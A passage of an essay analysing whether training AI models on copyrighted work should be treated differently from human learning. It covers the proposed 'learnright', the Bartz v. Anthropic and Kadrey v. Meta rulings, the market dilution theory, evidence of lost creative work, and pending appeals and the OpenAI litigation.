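Gwern takes future incentives seriously too, but only in some cases. He isn't troubled when an artist loses a sale to a better imitator, because competition is supposed to push artists to improve. He is more concerned about newspapers. If an AI system can fetch and summarise this morning's article, readers have little reason to subscribe, and the paper may not be able to afford its next investigation. This loss would be just as bad if every editor had foreseen it, so for future work the argument has to be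 about whether publishing is still worthwhile.

### A right over training itself

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) take roughly the view that machine learning and human learning deserve different treatment, as Newton-Rex argues, but that present copyright law may not provide it. They consider the outcome of the American lawsuits highly uncertain. They propose giving copyright owners a new exclusive right to license AI training, a "learnright", because AI systems can process vast amounts of material far faster and more cheaply than people can. They expect market competition to keep the fees reasonable, since a model can learn from many different sources.

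A learnright would fit Newton-Rex's moral argument better than the law on copying does. A company would need a licence to train on second-hand books it had bought and scanned. It would presumably also need one to train on songs as they played, even without saving a copy, since the right would cover the training itself. People could still learn for free. But to accept that a learnright is necessary, Newton-Rex would have to concede that existing law may not forbid unlicensed training, and he has shown no sign of doing so. Publishers Weekly reported that he said in Washington there was "no way" that fair use could justify such training.

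Some people who sympathise with artists oppose the proposal. giovanh thinks that a new property right over learning would do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve, and Doctorow warns that any requirement to get permission for analysis would also damage search engines and archives. The right's effects would depend heavily on how it was drafted. A right over all AI training would cover a content moderation system that learns from books and social media posts, which the Copyright Office gives as an example of a use with a different purpose from the originals. Congress could exempt such systems and charge only for models whose output competes with the works they trained on, but payment would then depend on competition rather than on training alone.

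A learnright could encourage people to publish new work, but older works would remain a difficulty because they have already been written. If Congress extended the right to them, the justification would have to be that their authors deserve a share, and Gwern does not accept that as a purpose of copyright.

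## Whether competition with creators separates training from learning

Newton-Rex's best reason for treating AI training differently from human learning is that a model competes with the people whose work it was trained on. Two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered this argument in June 2025. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), thought such competition was no concern of copyright law, while Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thought developers would often lose because of it. Both still ruled for the developer on the training itself.

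### The schoolchildren comparison

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had trained the models on selections from more than seven million pirated copies of books and from printed books it later bought and scanned. Alsup accepted most of what the authors said about the training. He assumed that Anthropic wanted their books for the quality of the writing, that its models had memorised works they trained on, and that an explosion of competing works would follow. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever shown a user text that infringed their copyright.

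The authors themselves compared training a model on their books to using the books to teach a person to read and write, and argued that they were entitled to refuse. Alsup answered that authors can't stop anyone from learning from their work. He wrote that their complaint about competition was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition.

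Alsup assumed that the flood of new works would come, so better evidence of lost sales would not have changed his answer. Newton-Rex's figures about songs per second don't rebut this argument either, because Alsup's objection was to the kind of harm being claimed, whatever its size.

Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic got the books. Scanning the purchased ones was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper book that Anthropic owned and the files stayed inside the company. Building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not, even though Anthropic later trained on some of them. Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated books, and Anthropic settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* that the settlement resolves only past liability for pirated works. So Anthropic paid the authors for acquiring pirated copies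 of their books, not for the competition that Newton-Rex complains about.

### Why Chhabria disagreed

In the other case, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta, which had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from pirate sites and used them to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that this use was highly transformative. But he called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that "a single individual could employ to generate countless competing works".

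Scale also counted in Meta's favour. It gave Chhabria a second reason to reject the law professors' comparison of Llama to a student. A professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Llama can help anyone to write. Meta's copying could therefore multiply new expression in a way that teaching can't, which favoured the company on the first fair use factor. Newton-Rex treats scale as a reason to restrict training, but scale also produces some of the benefit that copyright is supposed to encourage.

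On the fourth factor, market harm, Chhabria considered three ways the training might have hurt the authors. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them. The second, which the authors cared about most, was that they had lost licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because anyone who copies without a licence deprives the owner of a fee for that copying, so the owner would always win if the lost fee counted as harm. Alsup also refused to count lost training fees. To argue that AI companies caused harm, Newton-Rex therefore has to show some injury other than their failure to pay for training.

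Competition from new works was the third possibility, and Chhabria thought it far more promising.

### Market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that a flood of AI works counts as market harm even when none of them copies a particular work. A romance novel written by a model substitutes for one written by a person if somebody buys it instead. Courts have rarely needed to consider this kind of substitution, because one new novel has hardly any effect on the sales of another. Chhabria thought language models were different because they can generate "literally millions" of competing works.

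He expected some authors to suffer more than others. He thought readers who want Agatha Christie's books will still buy them, but large numbers of AI-generated mysteries might prevent the next Christie from getting noticed. He considered news articles and gardening guides more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He also suggested that training for a non-profit purpose such as medical research might be fair use even if it caused some dilution, which is close to Newton-Rex's uncertain view of GPT-1.

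The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a month earlier. It reasoned that the statute refers to any effect on the potential market for a work, and that thousands of AI romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones in the training data. AI songs could also take royalties from pools that musicians share. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about what a 1992 case implies for AI training. The games company Accolade had copied Sega's code to work out how to make cartridges for Sega's console. The appeals court thought this was probably fair use, although Accolade's games would compete with Sega's. Alsup cites the case to show that copyright doesn't protect against competition. Chhabria replies that Accolade needed only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model writes better because it trained on authors'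 expression. That difference distinguishes a model from Accolade but not from a human novelist, who also writes better because she has read other people's expression. Nobody thinks her novels compete unfairly, and the model differs from her only in scale.

Meta won because the authors had barely mentioned dilution. They left it out of their complaint and offered only an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI books were "flooding Amazon". Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books, how many sales they took, and how much worse this was because Meta had trained on copyrighted works. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. That evidence is fairly weak, since it covered a short period and most of the plaintiffs were famous, but the authors offered no evidence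 to counter it.

Chhabria admitted that the result might be in "significant tension with reality", and his ruling binds only those thirteen authors. The Authors Guild welcomed his rejection of the comparison between training AI and teaching people. Chhabria also dismissed the warning that a ruling against developers would halt the technology. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and he thought that companies expecting that much revenue would find a way to pay for books.

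### The case against counting competition

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *EFF to Courts* that copyright is meant to promote new markets, ideas and creators, and that protecting established rights holders from them would defeat that purpose. They compare the alarm about AI with earlier panics. The composer John Philip Sousa said in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy composition, and portrait painters feared the camera. Neither fear came true, and cheap photography led to photojournalism, which nobody had expected.

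Earlier technologies that competed with creators did not all depend on the creators' work. A camera works without anyone's paintings, but makers of piano rolls and records needed composers' songs, and in 1909 Congress responded by requiring them to pay composers two cents a copy. The machines stayed in use and the composers got paid, which is roughly what Newton-Rex wants for AI.

Opponents of the market dilution theory also make a constitutional argument. Congress may give authors exclusive rights only in "their respective Writings", and a new romance novel that copies nobody is not the writing of any earlier romance novelist. If courts treat its sales as harm to an earlier novelist, they give her a kind of claim over the whole genre, which copyright has always left open to everyone. On this view, judges would also be misusing fair use, a doctrine that protects free speech, to penalise new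 expression because of how somebody produced it.

That would be a strong argument against a rule that let novelists sue over AI novels. Market dilution is narrower, because it bears only on whether the developer was allowed to copy a novelist's book for training. A company that trained on licensed and out-of-copyright books could publish a million romances without owing that novelist anything. But if developers can't build a good model that way, letting novelists refuse the copying comes close to letting them keep out the competition.

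Sag (2026) objects in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative and collective harm. Each author sues over her own books, but no single book gives a model the ability to flood a market. If a developer removed one thriller from a training set of millions of books, the model would write thrillers just as well. Fair use law partly answers this objection, because courts also ask what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did. A judge can therefore consider the effect of copying all the thrillers at once.

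Sag does not rule out every claim of this sort, since he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. Chhabria said that training might be less transformative if a developer designed its model to produce works that compete with the originals. Both remarks leave more room for a claim against a song generator than against a general chatbot.

Other critics think Chhabria got the facts wrong. Techdirt's *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* (2025) says he gave market harm too much weight and probably predicted it wrongly. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to knowledge, wrote in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) that the evidence so far suggests AI "tends to enhance—rather than replace—human efforts".

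### Evidence of lost work

Newton-Rex thinks AI has already begun to replace creators. He cites a paper on the freelancing site Upwork that found an 8% fall in writing work after the release of ChatGPT, and an 18% fall for some tasks. Accounts of the paper differ on which tasks the 18% figure covers, so the 8% figure is safer to use.

A study reported in Harvard Business Review found larger falls. It tracked job postings on a freelancing platform before and after the new tools appeared, both for work that AI could do and for work that it couldn't easily do. Postings for writing jobs fell by 30%, and postings for image creation by 17%. Comparing the two kinds of work makes this the more useful evidence, because a general slump in freelancing would have affected both. Newton-Rex also mentions the illustrator Kelly McKernan, who reported a 33% loss of income. That is a serious loss for one person,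 but an illustrator's income can change a lot from year to year for other reasons.

At least for freelancers, these findings are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only helps people create. They are weaker evidence of market harm in the legal sense, because job postings reflect demand for new commissions, while the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for existing works. When a shop stops hiring someone to write product descriptions, that doesn't reduce sales of the books in the training data. The studies are more relevant to Newton-Rex's moral argument, where it makes little difference whether a writer loses royalties or a job.

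The supply of AI-generated music can far exceed demand. Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 50,000 the previous November. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. People probably listen to them even less than that, since up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. However, Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which may partly explain the low share.

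Musicians on Deezer therefore compete with many AI tracks, but those tracks get comparatively little listening. The figures don't rule out serious harm elsewhere. People choosing a song for themselves often care who made it, but a company that needs background music for an advert may not, and streaming figures would miss most of the work composers lose this way. A small share of streams can also matter where a service pays everyone from one pool. If AI tracks earned 3% of the royalties, everyone else would get 3% less.

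### Harm from AI and harm from training

None of this evidence isolates the harm that training on creators' work causes. The freelancing studies compare the periods before and after generative AI arrived. Chhabria said the proper comparison for market dilution is with a world where language models exist but none were trained on copyrighted books.

Suppose freelance writers lose 30 of every 100 jobs to a model trained on everything, and would have lost 20 to a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text. Unlicensed training would then be responsible for 10 of the 30. The studies Newton-Rex cites estimate something like the total loss, but not how much of it would have happened without unlicensed training.

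Chhabria expected the difference to be significant in most cases, because evidence before him showed that books make models more creative and better at long texts. Newton-Rex can't easily agree, because he also says that developers who license their data can build models that are just as capable. If so, the difference is small, and creators would lose most of the work he describes even if every company followed his rule. He could reply that creators would at least share in the proceeds, and that many might refuse to license their work, which would leave the models weaker. But the first reply is about who gets the money, and the second depends on licensed models being worse.

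Training is more closely connected to harm when users ask for a particular artist. If people type an illustrator's name into an image generator, it can usually produce pictures in her style only because it trained on her pictures or on copies of them. Copyright doesn't protect her style, and a human imitator could take the same commissions, but the imitator could complete only a few a week and would probably charge for them.

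### Appeals and the OpenAI litigation

In September 2026, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had allegedly used thousands of headnotes from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database to train a rival legal search engine. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross used them to teach its software to find relevant opinions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

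The ruling supports Newton-Rex's view that competition matters, but the competition was unusually direct. Ross took material from one company's product to replace that product, so it was clear whose market was at risk. A chatbot trained on a novel competes less directly with it, because the chatbot also translates emails and writes code. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that generative AI developers should be nervous anyway. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

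The largest pending case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, the New York Times and others. Publishers there assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. By 11 November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not yet ruled, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The two Californian decisions and the Third Circuit's do not bind him.

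Hendrix reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the film-maker Ken Burns joined outside briefs for the plaintiffs, while the American Library Association and Authors Alliance support OpenAI, so the dispute isn't simply between creators and technology companies. Several of the briefs argue against the market dilution theory. The EFF filed one of these because it thinks a narrower fair use rule would hurt people outside the case, including researchers and people with disabilities, as McSherry and Noble (2026) explain in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.

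OpenAI's answer to the news publishers relies partly on how rarely ChatGPT repeats their articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That figure could largely settle the question of market harm if Stein reasons as Alsup did. If he follows Chhabria, competition will remain an open question, and the publishers will need evidence that new AI text takes their readers. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable to such competition, because people who want to know what happened care less about who wrote the article than readers of novels do.

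PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up articles and uses them to answer a question. If the publishers' readership falls, they will have to show how much of the fall comes from training. A newspaper could lose subscribers to a chatbot that looks up its articles, even if the developer had never trained on them.
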